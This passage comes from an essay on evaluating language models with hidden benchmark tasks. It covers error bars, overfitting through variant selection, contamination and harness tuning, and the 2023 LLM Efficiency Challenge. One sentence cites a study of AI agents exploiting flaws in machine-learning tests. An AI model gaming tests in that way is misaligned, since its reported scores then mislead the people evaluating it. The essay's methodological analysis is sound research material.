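*A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (Milletarì and Kundu, 2026) derives a formula of the same form for repeated attempts at the same items. Enough attempts will make the average on a fixed benchmark as precise as we like, but they do not reduce the uncertainty about items outside the benchmark. In *L2-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of 1,000 language-teaching exercises with three runs each, differences between exercises made up 85 to 92 per cent of the variance, so further runs would have added very little precision.

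The formula also works for comparing two systems if $s_{ij}$ is the difference between their scores on the same item. Miller recommends this because two systems usually do badly on the same items, and taking the difference cancels out that shared difficulty.

In an invented example, system A's lead over system B varies between tasks with a standard deviation of 10 points. Within each task, one system is right and the other wrong on about a quarter of the items, which gives the item differences a standard deviation of about 50 points. Suppose first that each task has so many items that the error from sampling them is negligible. With five hidden tasks, the standard error of the lead is 10/√5, or about 4.5 points. We also have to estimate the spread between tasks from only five numbers, so a 95 per cent interval extends 2.78 standard errors to each side instead of the usual 1.96, which makes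 it plus or minus 12.4 points. With 55 tasks, the number of private games in ARC-AGI-3, the interval is plus or minus 2.7 points.

| Hidden tasks | Items per task | 95% interval for A's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 50 | ± 15.2 |
| 5 | 200 | ± 13.2 |
| 5 | 2,000 | ± 12.5 |
| 5 | unlimited | ± 12.4 |
| 55 | 20 | ± 4.1 |
| 55 | 200 | ± 2.9 |
| 55 | unlimited | ± 2.7 |

If model A leads model B by 8 points on five tasks, its true lead could be 20 points, or B could be ahead by 4. Writing ten times as many items for each of the five tasks would narrow the interval only from 13.2 to 12.5 points, which is too small a gain to justify the work. An organiser who can produce about 1,000 items would do better to spread them over 55 tasks, if that many are available, even though each task would then have only about 20.

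This happens even though items from the same task barely resemble each other in the example. The task accounts for under 4 per cent of the total variance, about as much as the repository does in Qiu's SWE-bench data. But 1,000 items from five tasks give an estimate only about as precise as 116 items from 116 different tasks would, and adding more items from the same five tasks could never raise that equivalent above 130.

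An organiser in the example would need almost 90 hidden tasks, even with unlimited items, to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a true lead of 3 points. This estimate comes from Miller's planning formula, with tasks in place of questions. Few organisers will have that many tasks with different goals, formats and scoring rules. A contest with five or ten can detect large differences between systems, but it can't reliably separate the top two.

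Clustered standard errors tend to be too small when there are very few tasks. The formula measures how far each task is from the average of the same few tasks, and these are on the whole closer to their own average than to the true one. With a single task, the deviations add up to zero, so the standard error is zero. With five tasks in the example, the formula and the usual multiplier of 1.96 would typically give an interval of about plus or minus 8 points. If the leads follow a bell curve, such intervals would contain the true lead about 85 per cent of the time. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, found in simulations that intervals of this type are too narrow on small datasets, with or without clustering. Qiu tried a related method that resamples whole repositories, and its intervals contained the true score 53 per cent of the time with two repositories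 and never with one.

Estimating the spread between tasks from other systems' results may work better. Qiu used ten randomly chosen SWE-bench submissions to predict how much more the score of each of 119 others would vary if the problems were concentrated in a few repositories. The prediction was within 3 per cent for a typical submission when there were at least two repositories. The error varied a good deal more across individual submissions, and the prediction might not hold for a system built in a novel way.

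*Agent Evaluation Reliability* makes a similar case for breadth with data from nine agent benchmarks, each roughly one task in the sense used here. It measures reliability as the share of the variance in models' scores that reflects lasting differences between the models. For the same total number of items, it projects a reliability of about 0.44 with one benchmark and 0.75 with all nine. Adding any number of items within a benchmark would raise reliability by at most 0.10, largely because most benchmarks had been run with only two or three harnesses.

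The paper then compared its model ranking with those from four outside benchmarks, using Kendall's tau, a measure of rank agreement that is 1 for identical orders and around 0 for unrelated ones. Tau averaged 0.79, against 0.46 for a ranking by plain average scores. This is encouraging, but three of the four comparisons involved only six or seven models.

### Learning from a sample of tasks

The number of tasks also matters to developers, who hope that what they learn from the development tasks will help with the hidden ones. *A Model of Inductive Bias Learning* (Baxter, 2000) gives conditions under which this is possible. In its model, an *environment* is a probability distribution *Q* over tasks. A learner receives *k* tasks drawn from *Q*, with *n* examples of each, and uses them to choose a *hypothesis space* *H*, the set of solutions it will consider for later tasks. A good *H* is small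 enough to search with few examples but still contains a good solution to most tasks from *Q*.

Baxter proved that if *k* and *n* are both large enough, then with probability at least 1 − δ, every *H* that the learner might choose satisfies

$$er_Q(H) \le \hat{er}(H) + \varepsilon$$

The left side is the expected error, on a new task from *Q*, of the best solution in *H*. The first term on the right is the average of the lowest errors that *H* allows on the examples from the *k* tasks, and ε is a margin chosen in advance. The theorem requires *k* to be at least

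$$\frac{256}{\varepsilon^2} \ln \frac{8C}{\delta}$$

where *C* measures how many meaningfully different hypothesis spaces the learner can choose from. A learner with more freedom therefore needs more tasks, and extra examples of each task are no substitute.

The bound is very conservative. It requires about 130,000 tasks for a margin of 0.1 and a 5 per cent chance of failure, even if *C* is only 1. Testing a frozen system takes far fewer tasks because there is nothing left to choose. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages of bounded quantities, 185 randomly drawn hidden tasks are enough for the same margin and confidence, however the scores are spread.

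Baxter's guarantee covers only new tasks from the same environment. In one experiment that Baxter describes, a program learned a measure of image similarity from 400 Japanese characters, then used it to learn 2,600 others. The theory gives no reason to expect that measure to help with faces. The learner also receives examples of each new task, which a frozen system may not. And the guarantee is about average error across tasks, so a learner with an average error of 0.1 could still have an error of 0.5 or more on up to a fifth of them.

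### When organisers pick the tasks by hand

The formulas above assume that tasks are drawn at random from a definite population. Nobody has a list of everything people might ask a language model to do, and organisers mostly choose hidden tasks by judgement. Even random sampling of items is uncommon. Bean and colleagues found that only 17.1 per cent of the benchmarks they reviewed used it at all. Another 12.3 per cent relied entirely on whatever data was easiest to get, and 27.0 per cent did so in part.

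Choosing tasks by hand can bias the result, and error bars don't include this bias. For example, organisers like tasks that a program can score. These tend to have short, definite answers, so a suite of them is poor evidence about open-ended work. Milletarì and Kundu point out that more attempts cannot correct an unrepresentative mix of tasks, and neither can more items. A sensible label doesn't guarantee that the tasks are representative either. *BenchBrowser* (2026) found that benchmarks meant to test the same skill sometimes rank models quite differently. For instance, two puzzle benchmarks do so because they emphasise different families of puzzle.

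The population is best defined as all the tasks that these organisers might have produced in the same way. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* assumes such a population for the items in its benchmarks. The assumption is reasonable for whole tasks if the organisers chose them without knowing how the competing systems would do. Choosing tasks for variety may even make the average score steadier than choosing them at random. In Qiu's data, taking five problems from each of eight repositories, out of ten that were large enough, gave slightly less variable scores than taking 40 random problems. But this population is much narrower than all unseen tasks, and the claim should be limited to it.

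Organisers can also report only how the systems did on these particular tasks, without treating them as a sample from a larger population. *Prediction-Powered Inference Across Many Tasks for AI Evaluation & Social Science Research* (2026) notes that evaluators often treat a test set built in advance as the whole population of interest. *Bounded Difference Concentration for Infinitely Exchangeable Sequences* (2026) does something similar with the four broad domains of MMLU, a large collection of exam questions, to avoid estimating the variation between domains from only four of them. In the invented example, five fixed tasks with 200 items each give an interval of plus or minus 3.1 points, compared with plus or minus 13.2 for tasks in general. Each interval is correct for its own claim, but the narrower one doesn't support a claim about unseen tasks.

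Rankings tend to carry over better than scores. Freiesleben and Zezulka conclude that ImageNet results are a poor guide to absolute error rates on other collections of photographs but a fairly good guide to which classifier will do better. *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (2026) reports that 25 entries ranked almost the same on held-out tasks as on public ones, with a Kendall's tau of 0.87, and that their scores on the two sets differed by only 2.7 points on average. The invented example suggests one reason rankings carry over better, which is that a lead can be estimated more precisely than a system's average score. If each system's scores vary between tasks with a standard deviation of 20 points, five tasks fix its average only to within about 25 points, twice the uncertainty in the lead. A ranking is enough for awarding a prize, but it doesn't show that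 any system generalises, because the top one may still fail most of the tasks.

Hand-picked tasks can also refute a sweeping claim. If a system is supposed to handle any written request, one fair task that it consistently fails is a counterexample, however the organiser chose it.

Organisers who pick a suite by hand can still choose at random which tasks to publish. If they publish four tasks out of ten, there are 210 possible choices. If publishing a task made no difference to a team's score on it, the team would have had the same ten scores whichever four were published. The organisers can then count how many of the 210 choices would have produced a *development gap* (the score on development tasks minus the score on hidden tasks) at least as large as the real one. If only five would, a gap that large had about a 2.4 per cent probability of arising by chance, and the team's preparation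 probably helped more with the published tasks than with the hidden ones. This conclusion holds even if the ten tasks don't represent any wider set of tasks.

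## Why results on development tasks mislead

Suppose a team in the invented contest scores 75 per cent on the four development tasks and 55 per cent on the six hidden ones. A 20-point development gap can have several causes, which often occur together. The table lists five and how each tends to show up in the results.

| Cause of the gap | Likely trace in the results |
|---|---|
| The team tried many variants and kept the best | The gap grows with the number of variants, and the winner's lead shrinks on any fresh set of tasks |
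| The model trained on data that resembles the development tasks | Scores rise on tasks of the same type or format, and stay flat or fall elsewhere |
| The team built prompts, routers or a harness for the development tasks | The same model does as well or better on the hidden tasks without them |
| The development tasks are easier or cover fewer skills | Untuned models show a gap too, and often people do |
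| Somebody chose the development tasks because they predicted the ranking of earlier models | Earlier models still fit the prediction, but new ones don't |

If the development tasks were easier than the held-out tasks, systems would score higher on them even if no team had looked at them, so overfitting does not cause this gap. The other causes all involve someone fitting a system, or the choice of tasks, to what they already knew.

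### Choosing the best of many variants

Suppose a contest publishes six development tasks, and a team trains twenty variants of a model on different mixtures of data. All twenty are equally good across tasks in general, but on any single task their scores vary with a standard deviation of 6 points. For example, one variant happens to suit dialogue summaries and another arithmetic.

By the variance formula in the previous section, each variant's average over six tasks has a standard error of 6/√6, or about 2.4 points. The highest of twenty independent draws from a bell curve lies, on average, 1.87 standard deviations above the mean. So the best variant will look better than average by about

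$$1.87 \times \frac{6}{\sqrt{6}} \approx 4.6 \text{ points}$$

Its expected advantage on the hidden tasks is zero, because suiting the six development tasks doesn't make it suit six others. The team will therefore report, in good faith, a 4.6-point improvement that isn't real.

Trying more variants increases this illusory lead, but only slowly. The best of 100 would look 6.1 points better than average, and the best of 1,000 would look 7.9 points better. The number of development tasks matters much more. With 24 tasks, the illusory lead of the best of 20 variants falls to 2.3 points.

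Real variants differ in quality, so choosing by development score is still sensible. If the variants' true averages had a standard deviation of 2 points, the winner would appear 5.9 points better than average but actually be about 2.4 points better. But reporting the winner's development score as an independent measurement is a mistake, because that score guided the choice.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) documented this kind of selection on Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard where visitors type a request, see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The Arena estimates each model's strength from its wins and losses, allowing for the strength of its opponents. Its organisers let some companies test variants privately and publish only the one they preferred. Singh and colleagues counted the private variants tested in the first three months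 of 2025 and found 27 from Meta, which was about to release Llama 4, and ten from Google.

They also submitted two identical copies of one of their own models. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. Each score had a margin of error of about 21 points, so chance could easily explain the 17-point difference. A company that could choose to publish only the higher score would still have gained several places by luck. If 27 equally good variants had the same margin of error (taken as a 95 per cent interval), the best would score about 21 points above their average by chance. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, though some of that difference may have been real.

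The paper's simulation is less useful because its reported gains are inconsistent, at about 100 points from ten variants in one place and about 50 points from twenty in another. Most of the paper's authors work at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, as they acknowledge. That is a reason to treat their criticism of the organisers with care, but we would expect the result with identical copies from chance alone.

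### Why Kaggle competitors overfitted so little

The best evidence that people worry too much about reusing a test set comes from Kaggle, which hosts machine-learning competitions. Kaggle randomly divides each competition's test set into a public and a private part. Participants see their public scores throughout the competition, and their private scores decide the winner at the end. If they overfit to the public part, their public scores should be higher than their private ones.

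Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues (2019), in *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, compared public and private scores in 120 classification competitions, each with at least 1,000 submissions. They looked most closely at the 34 competitions scored by accuracy. In most of these, the average difference between the two scores was within 2 points of zero, and it was about as likely to be negative as positive. They then looked at the top tenth of submissions, where overfitting should be worst, in the four most popular competitions, one of which had more than 35,000 submissions. In two of the four, the scores were almost the same. In the other two they differed by about 1 point, and in one of those the private scores were higher.

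In a more sensitive test, gaps too large to be due to chance were more common among the top tenth of submissions than among teams' first attempts, as we would expect if people had adapted to the public scores. But the gaps were too small to matter for most purposes.

The size of the test set helps to explain why. The Allstate Purchase Prediction Challenge had 24,532 submissions and 59,657 public test items, and accuracy was around 55 per cent, so the standard error of a public score was about 0.2 points. Even if all the submissions had been independent and equally good, the best would have looked only about 0.8 points better than average. In the invented example, picking the best of twenty variants produced a much larger illusory gain because the team compared them on six tasks instead of nearly 60,000 randomly chosen items. Roelofs and colleagues tentatively suggest using at least 10,000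 test examples as protection, but no organiser could produce 10,000 different tasks.

A more basic reason the result need not extend to new tasks is that Kaggle splits its items at random. Whatever a participant learns about the public part, including the format, the labels and the quirks of the data source, is therefore also true of the private part. A program that can only classify one company's product photographs would show no gap between its public and private scores. Kaggle therefore provides good evidence that people can reuse a large test set to measure progress on a known task, but it doesn't test whether their systems can do a different one.

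Five of the 34 accuracy competitions had larger gaps. Three had a public or private part of at most 209 items, and a fourth had a flawed split. The fifth, on decoding brain activity, is the closest to a held-out task split. Its test set had about 4,000 recordings from only seven people, and Roelofs and colleagues found from its documentation that the organisers had divided the recordings by person instead of at random. Public scores were a poor guide to private ones. One competition with so few people is weak evidence, but it points in the expected direction. Roelofs and colleagues suspect that differences between development and test data are a more pressing problem than reusing a test set.

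### Training on data that resembles the development tasks

In the simplest case, a model has learned some of the public questions. GSM8k is a widely used public set of arithmetic word problems for schoolchildren. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024), in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, commissioned 1,205 similar new problems, called GSM1k, from people who used no language model.

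This comparison depends on the new problems being as hard as the old ones, and the evidence that they are is unusually good. People shown four old problems and one new one picked out the new one 21.8 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for guessing. In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.07 old problems or 4.36 new ones, so the new problems were slightly easier if anything. Two models that predate GSM8k also each did about equally well on both sets.

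Some models were up to 8 per cent less accurate on the new problems. (Cruz and Aji quote a drop of 13 per cent, but the current version of the paper reports 8.) Phi and Mistral models did worse on the new problems at almost every size. Models that assigned a higher probability to the text of GSM8k tended to lose more accuracy, which suggests that they had partly memorised it. Phi-2 lost 6 per cent but still solved more than half of the new problems.

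The strongest models of mid-2024 scored about the same on both sets. Mistral Large was the only Mistral model without a gap. Mistral probably didn't remove GSM8k from the training data of its largest model alone, so Zhang, Da and colleagues infer that a capable enough model learns to solve such problems even if it has also seen the answers. Their results stop in July 2024, when the best models already scored above 95 per cent on GSM8k. A more capable model would get nearly everything right on both sets whether or not it had memorised one of them, so school arithmetic is of little use for detecting memorisation in today's models.

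GSM1k has new items from an old task, and this kind of test can miss overfitting completely. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (2026) reports training a model on reworded versions of half the items in MuSR, a benchmark of reasoning about stories. Accuracy rose by about 20 points on both halves but did not rise on another benchmark from the same domain. An organiser who had held out half the MuSR items would have seen a large improvement and no development gap. In programming, however, training on reworded items from one benchmark also improved scores on a second.

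Developers usually search their training data for test items before using it, but *BAITBENCH* (2026), a study of how AI agents exploit flaws in machine-learning tests, points out that searches for matching text miss paraphrases and other near-duplicates. The developers of the open model Olmo 3 filtered its training data for duplicates, but the soft-contamination researchers still found many reworded benchmark items in it.

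A model can also prepare for a benchmark without seeing anything close to its individual questions. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, compared 56 base models with between 70 million and 70 billion parameters. They wanted to know whether models trained after November 2023 did better than earlier ones that had used the same amount of computation, so they fitted the equation

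$$A = \alpha \max(0, \log C - c_e) + \theta N + r$$

Here *A* is a model's accuracy, *C* is the computation used to train it, and *r* is the accuracy of random guessing. Models begin to beat guessing at the point $c_e$, and α is how fast they improve from there. *N* is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, so θ is the newer models' lead at equal computation. This lead was about 7 points on MMLU, the collection of exam questions, and 19 points on GSM8k.

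They then fine-tuned every model on the same data before testing it. For MMLU this was about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks, and for GSM8k about 600,000 mathematics problems. The newer models' lead fell to about half a point on each benchmark. Accuracy still rose closely with computation, so the fine-tuning had not simply brought every model to the same score. The older models gained much more from it, presumably because the newer ones had already trained on similar material.

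Two further experiments support this explanation. When the researchers fine-tuned only some copies of the older models, those copies gained a lead of 8.6 points on MMLU and 22.3 on GSM8k, much like the newer models' real lead. The lead disappeared when they fine-tuned the other copies too. The researchers also tested all the models on two other benchmarks, ARC Challenge (school science questions, unrelated to the ARC puzzles) and HellaSwag. These are usually scored by checking which answer the model gives the highest probability as a continuation of the question, and the newer models had no clear lead by this method. They did have a lead, about the same size as on MMLU, when the researchers listed the answers and asked the models to choose one, as MMLU does. Since the questions were the same in both formats, the lead appeared because the newer models had become better at multiple-choice tests,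 not because they had memorised the questions.

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues do not regard such training as cheating. But if all four development tasks are multiple-choice, the improvement will look like general progress until the model is tested on a hidden task with a different format.

Singh and colleagues found a similar pattern when they fine-tuned models on a fixed amount of data and raised the share of Arena conversations from zero to 70 per cent. The win rate on ArenaHard, a test that closely tracks the Arena's rankings, rose from 23.5 to 49.9 per cent, with little benefit on other tasks.

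Unlike choosing among variants, training on data from the development tasks can make a system worse at the hidden tasks. Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *Don't Make Your LLM an Evaluation Benchmark Cheater*, continued training several small models only on the training sets of popular benchmarks, then tested them on three tasks from outside those benchmarks. LLaMA-2-7B went from solving 26.8 per cent of the programming problems in HumanEval within ten attempts to solving 8.5 per cent, and its score for summarising news articles fell from 8.67 to 0.25.

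Most of the damage to the model's summarising was probably superficial. After general instruction tuning, the damaged model scored 8.55 at summarising, compared with 8.64 for a copy given the same tuning but never trained on the benchmark data. Training on the benchmark data had apparently made it give very short answers, and a little ordinary training removed that habit. The model did not fully recover at programming, where it scored 20.7 per cent, compared with 28.7 per cent for the copy. The experiment was deliberately extreme, and a team that mixed in other data would probably see less damage. But a frozen submission gets no further training before it is tested on the hidden tasks, so a bad habit lowers its score as much as a missing ability would.

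### Prompts, routers and harnesses built for the published tasks

A team can also overfit through its harness. Suppose the harness includes a *router* that sends each request to one of four prompts, one for each development task. The shuffled recipe in the hidden set is full of quantities, so the router sends it to the arithmetic prompt, which requires a single number as the reply. The model replies "450" and scores zero on a task it could have done without the harness.

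Running the same model on the hidden tasks without the router would reveal the problem. Testing on fresh dialogues and arithmetic problems would miss it, because the router would still send them to the right prompts. Cruz and Aji point out that when a benchmark pairs a public test set with a private one for the same task, developers can still over-optimise for that task. STeP's hand-written rules for WebArena's websites are a real example, and the question also arises with harnesses for the public ARC-AGI-3 games, discussed below.

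Other choices only look general. A limit on answer length, an instruction to reply with one letter, or a rule that the model must always reason before answering may have been kept because it raised scores on four particular tasks. A team that makes fifty such choices and keeps whatever helps has, in effect, also selected the best of many variants.

Learning is harder to distinguish from overfitting in agents that improve their own notes or tools with practice. *GDPevo* (2026), a benchmark for such agents, has 24 groups of business tasks. Each group has five practice tasks and five test tasks in the same business environment. If a practice task demonstrates the whole procedure needed in a test task, the agent may improve just by copying it. If the two are unrelated, the agent has nothing useful to learn, so a failure to improve is uninformative. *GDPevo* therefore spreads individual rules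 across the practice tasks and combines them differently in the test tasks. It also records which practice task teaches each rule that earns marks in the test. With such records, an organiser can check whether an agent improved only where it could copy a procedure or also where it had to combine rules in a new way.

### Easier tasks and narrower coverage

Development tasks may be easier than hidden ones or require fewer skills. This often happens by accident because, as shash42 notes in *What does your benchmark actually measure?*, benchmark makers tend to choose tasks that are easy to collect and quick to check automatically. For example, an organiser who publishes four ready-made datasets and then writes six new tasks for the final test will probably make the two sets differ in this way.

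Narrow coverage also affects rankings. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, ranked 61 models on 24 benchmarks and compared every pair of rankings. Kendall's tau averaged only 0.52. Ignoring ties, two benchmarks agreed on which of two models was better about 76 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance. Average tau was not much higher between benchmarks of the same kind, at 0.55 for mathematics and 0.54 for language understanding.

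A good part of this disagreement came from models being unequally prepared for the benchmarks, though people often attribute it to models having different strengths. When the researchers fine-tuned each model on each benchmark's own training data before ranking them again, average agreement rose to 0.76, which means that two benchmarks put about 88 per cent of model pairs in the same order. Agreement rose for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks. The models had at most 14 billion parameters and most of the benchmarks were multiple-choice, so the figures may be different for large models on open-ended work.

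A team that picks its base model by development scores may therefore choose one whose makers happened to train it on similar datasets, when another would do better on the hidden tasks. The study's remedy can't be used in a contest, because a task is no longer hidden if teams can fine-tune on its data.

### Small sets that predicted earlier rankings

Running every model on a large benchmark is expensive, so researchers look for a small subset that gives nearly the same results. They typically take older models whose scores on the whole benchmark are known, choose perhaps 50 items, and fit an equation that predicts each model's full score from its answers to those items. They then run a new model on only those 50 items and use the equation to estimate its full score.

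Zhang, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark*, tested 11 benchmark prediction methods on 19 benchmarks, with at least 84 models for each benchmark. In one test, they divided the models into old and new at random. In the other, they used the weakest half as the old models and the strongest 30 per cent as the new ones, which is closer to how people use benchmarks. The table shows the average error in points for three methods.

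| Method | Similar models, 50 items | Similar models, 200 items | Stronger models, 50 items | Stronger models, 200 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average score on random items | 4.8 | 2.1 | 4.6 | 2.0 |
| Best of 10,000 random subsets, with a fitted equation | 2.7 | 1.4 | 12.8 | 11.1 |
| Random items, with an average corrected by prediction | 3.3 | 1.8 | 4.0 | 2.0 |

Out of 10,000 subsets of items, the one that best predicted the older, weaker models' scores also worked very well for similar models. For stronger models, its error was almost three times that of a plain average of 50 random items. Using four times as many items barely helped, because the equation described which items the weaker models tended to get right together, and the stronger models succeeded on different combinations.

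The corrected average held up better. It also predicts the new model's answers from those of the old models, but uses the predictions only to adjust the plain average for an unrepresentative sample. When the predictions are uninformative, the adjustment has little effect. However, the corrected average was only modestly better than the plain average, and the advantage almost disappeared with 200 items.

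The study examined items within benchmarks, but a team that picks development tasks because they reproduced last year's ranking takes a similar risk. Predicting results on a new task is even harder. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) predicts a model's missing benchmark scores from the available scores, and names a shortage of results and a lack of similar benchmarks as possible sources of error. *Benchmark Prediction with Sparse and Unpaired Cached Responses* (2026) covers models that nobody has run on the target task, but its method still needs other models' answers to that task. A newly written hidden task has no such answers until the organisers run the submissions.

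### Telling overfitting from harder hidden tasks

A higher score on development tasks than on hidden tasks doesn't by itself prove overfitting, because the hidden tasks may be harder. In the invented results below, two teams start from the same base model and reach the same development score.

| | Development tasks | Hidden tasks | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 92 | 78 | 14 |
| Base model with a plain prompt | 50 | 35 | 15 |
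| Team X | 65 | 50 | 15 |
| Team Y | 65 | 37 | 28 |

Team X's gap is no larger than that of a model that nobody tuned. Its work raised both scores by 15 points, so the improvement carried over completely. Team Y gained 15 points on the development tasks and only 2 on the hidden ones. We can express this as an excess gap, where *T* stands for the tuned system's scores and *B* for the baseline's:

$$(T_{dev} - T_{hidden}) - (B_{dev} - B_{hidden})$$

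The excess is 0 for team X and 13 points for team Y. Both figures are estimates and, like any difference between systems, have wide error bars when there are few tasks.

An untuned baseline is the most useful of the available checks, but the base model may have trained on the development tasks, and subtracting its results then hides that overfitting. Adding a model from before the tasks were published helps, provided that it can do some of them. A model that fails nearly everything will show no gap even if one set is much harder than the other. The two old models in the GSM1k study were GPT-2 and GPT-NeoX, and Zhou and colleagues measured a smaller model from GPT-NeoX's makers at about 2 per cent on GSM8k. The soft-contamination researchers likewise recommend a control benchmark on which the model scores well above chance.

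The other weakness is that tuning may help less with harder tasks for reasons unrelated to overfitting. If the hidden tasks were far too hard for the base model, no prompt could have raised its score by much. In the example, Team X gained 15 points on the hidden tasks, which rules this out. If no team had gained anything on them, it would be much harder to tell whether every team had overfitted or the tasks were too hard.

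Human scores avoid the problem of contaminated baselines, as long as the people have not practised the published tasks and work under the same conditions on both sets. In the invented results, people also do 14 points worse on the hidden tasks, which is evidence that these are harder. But tasks that are equally hard for people may not be equally hard for models. Zhang, Da and colleagues knew that language models struggle with large numbers, so they discarded some of their new problems until the answers were about as large as those in GSM8k. Human solving times might not have revealed this difference in difficulty for models.

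Comparing how systems rank on the development and hidden tasks can also help reveal overfitting. If the hidden tasks are simply harder for every system, the scores fall but the order stays much the same, whereas the order changes if some teams overfitted and others didn't. But the order may also stay the same because all the teams overfitted to a similar degree, and a change in order doesn't prove overfitting. The twenty equally good variants would rank in an unrelated order on the hidden tasks, and Roelofs and colleagues chose not to study rank changes on Kaggle because closely matched entries swap places by chance.

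Rankings can also change because the two sets of tasks require different skills. To distinguish this from overfitting, the organisers can run several untuned models on both sets. If the untuned models' rankings change about as much as those of the teams' systems, the difference between the tasks is probably the cause. If the untuned models keep their order but the teams' systems change theirs by more than chance would explain, overfitting is more likely.

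## The 2023 LLM Efficiency Challenge: open tasks, then hidden ones

The LLM Efficiency Challenge was a fine-tuning contest at the NeurIPS conference in 2023. The organisers scored entries on six published tasks and then on tasks they had kept secret. Among the entries they compared, scores on the two sets were almost unrelated. The organisers and several teams later wrote about the contest, so we can see how people prepared and whether that fits the organisers' explanations for the result.

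### One model, one graphics card, one day

The organisers, from Meta, Microsoft Research and elsewhere, wanted to show that people without a large computing budget could adapt a language model. Each team chose an open base model without instruction tuning and fine-tuned it for at most 24 hours on one graphics card. One track used the Nvidia 4090, a gaming card with 24 gigabytes of memory, and the other used the A100, a data-centre card with 40 gigabytes. The organisers ranked the tracks separately.

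Teams could train on public datasets or on text generated with an approved open model, but not on anything written by ChatGPT or GPT-4. Saroufim and colleagues count 182 registered teams and 225 submissions. They estimate that a final training run cost as little as 7 dollars on a rented 4090 and 20 dollars on an A100. The experiments before the final run cost far more. In *LLM Fine-tuning Challenge at NeurIPS*, Schuurmans and Ginn report a total bill of just under 2,500 euros.

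Teams could read in advance on the LLM Efficiency Challenge website that the hidden tasks would include multiple-choice questions on logical reasoning and "conversational chat tasks". According to the starter kit, a set of sample code for entrants, some tasks would come from HELM and others would not. HELM is a testing framework from Stanford that runs a model on many tasks, called scenarios, and reports several measures for each.

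### The ten tasks

Yang and Saroufim, in *LLM efficiency challenge*, list six open and four hidden tasks.

| Stage | Task | What the model has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Open | MMLU | Answer multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects |
| Open | TruthfulQA | Answer questions that people often get wrong because of a common misconception |
| Open | BBQ | Answer questions that invite a socially biased answer |
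| Open | CNN/DailyMail | Summarise a news story |
| Open | GSM8K | Solve arithmetic word problems |
| Open | BIG-bench | Do a selection from more than 200 varied tasks |
| Hidden | SAMSum | Summarise a chat between friends |
| Hidden | corr2cause | Judge whether a causal claim follows from a set of correlations |
| Hidden | MATH | Solve competition mathematics problems |
| Hidden | ETHICS | Make moral judgements of five kinds |

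The four hidden tasks were moderately novel, but none required a new kind of interaction. SAMSum involves summarising chats instead of news, and MATH contains much harder maths problems than GSM8K. ETHICS and corr2cause cover new subjects, but the model still chooses between a few options, as it does for MMLU.

All four were also public datasets, so the organisers hid only which ones they had chosen. Several teams had trained on some of this data, as described below. *LLM evaluation at scale with the NeurIPS Large Language Model Efficiency Challenge*, an article from Mozilla.ai, a company that helped to check the entries, wrongly says that the hidden data had never been public.

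In the open stage each entry had 300 minutes to answer 600 questions, or 30 seconds per question. In the hidden stage it had 600 minutes to answer 5,000, or 7.2 seconds per question. Unanswered questions scored zero, and about 30 per cent of submissions did not finish. A slow system could therefore do well on the open tasks but run out of time on the hidden ones. Saroufim and colleagues say the top models all finished.

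The open stage was small because the organisers didn't have enough computing power to evaluate every entry in full. *Efficient Evaluation for Efficient Training* (Choshen, 2023), a talk at the contest's workshop, put a full HELM evaluation at about 4,000 hours of graphics-card time per model and recommended keeping many datasets but using fewer examples from each. This is sensible for the reasons given earlier about tasks and items. But if the 600 questions were spread evenly, each open task had only about 100, and an accuracy of 65 per cent on 100 questions has a standard error of nearly 5 points. That is precise enough to eliminate the worst entries, which was the organisers' aim, but not to rank close competitors.

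### How one bad task sinks a score

The organisers compared entries by *win rate*, which is how often an entry beats the other entries on a given measure. Some tasks had several measures. For MMLU, HELM also records accuracy after small disturbances such as spelling mistakes (robustness) and after changes to words that indicate race or gender (fairness). Averaging an entry's win rates over a task's measures gives its mean win rate *w* for that task. The score for a stage with *n* tasks is the geometric mean of these:

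$$S = (w_1 \times w_2 \times \dots \times w_n)^{1/n}$$

An entry that beats 60 per cent of its rivals on five tasks but only 5 per cent on the sixth has an average win rate of 0.51, but its score, the geometric mean, is 0.40. A second entry that beats 45 per cent of its rivals on every task scores 0.45 and ranks higher, despite being worse on five of the six tasks. A win rate of zero on any task makes the score zero.

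The final score gave the hidden tasks twice the weight of the open ones:

$$\text{Final} = \tfrac{1}{3} S_{open} + \tfrac{2}{3} S_{hidden}$$

Jindal, Rajpoot and Parikh won the 4090 track with their model Birbal, and their paper, *Birbal* (2024), reports the win rates of the track's top three teams.

| Entry | SAMSum | corr2cause | MATH | ETHICS | Hidden score | Open score | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
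| Birbal | 0.38 | 0.87 | 0.75 | 0.55 | 0.61 | 0.52 | 0.58 |
| Second place | 0.21 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.41 | 0.32 | 0.63 | 0.42 |
| Third place | 0.65 | 0.62 | 0.25 | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.21 | 0.38 |

Each hidden score is the geometric mean of the four win rates to its left. Saroufim and colleagues mention five hidden scenarios, but these four win rates reproduce the scores exactly, so a fifth either didn't count in the final or comes from dividing the same tasks differently.

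The third-placed entry lost most of its open score because it answered nothing correctly on two tasks, BIG-bench and GSM8K, in the final evaluation. It was a fine-tuned version of Mistral-7B, which scores 29 per cent on BIG-bench and 33 per cent on GSM8K without tuning. A fault in the format or the software therefore seems more likely than a lack of ability. If so, the entry's open score is a poor measure of its ability on the open tasks.

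Win rates also don't measure how well any entry did in absolute terms. Birbal had a win rate of 0.75 on MATH but solved only 12 per cent of the problems. The runner-up solved 7 per cent and the third-placed entry 5 per cent.

### From 225 submissions to two winners

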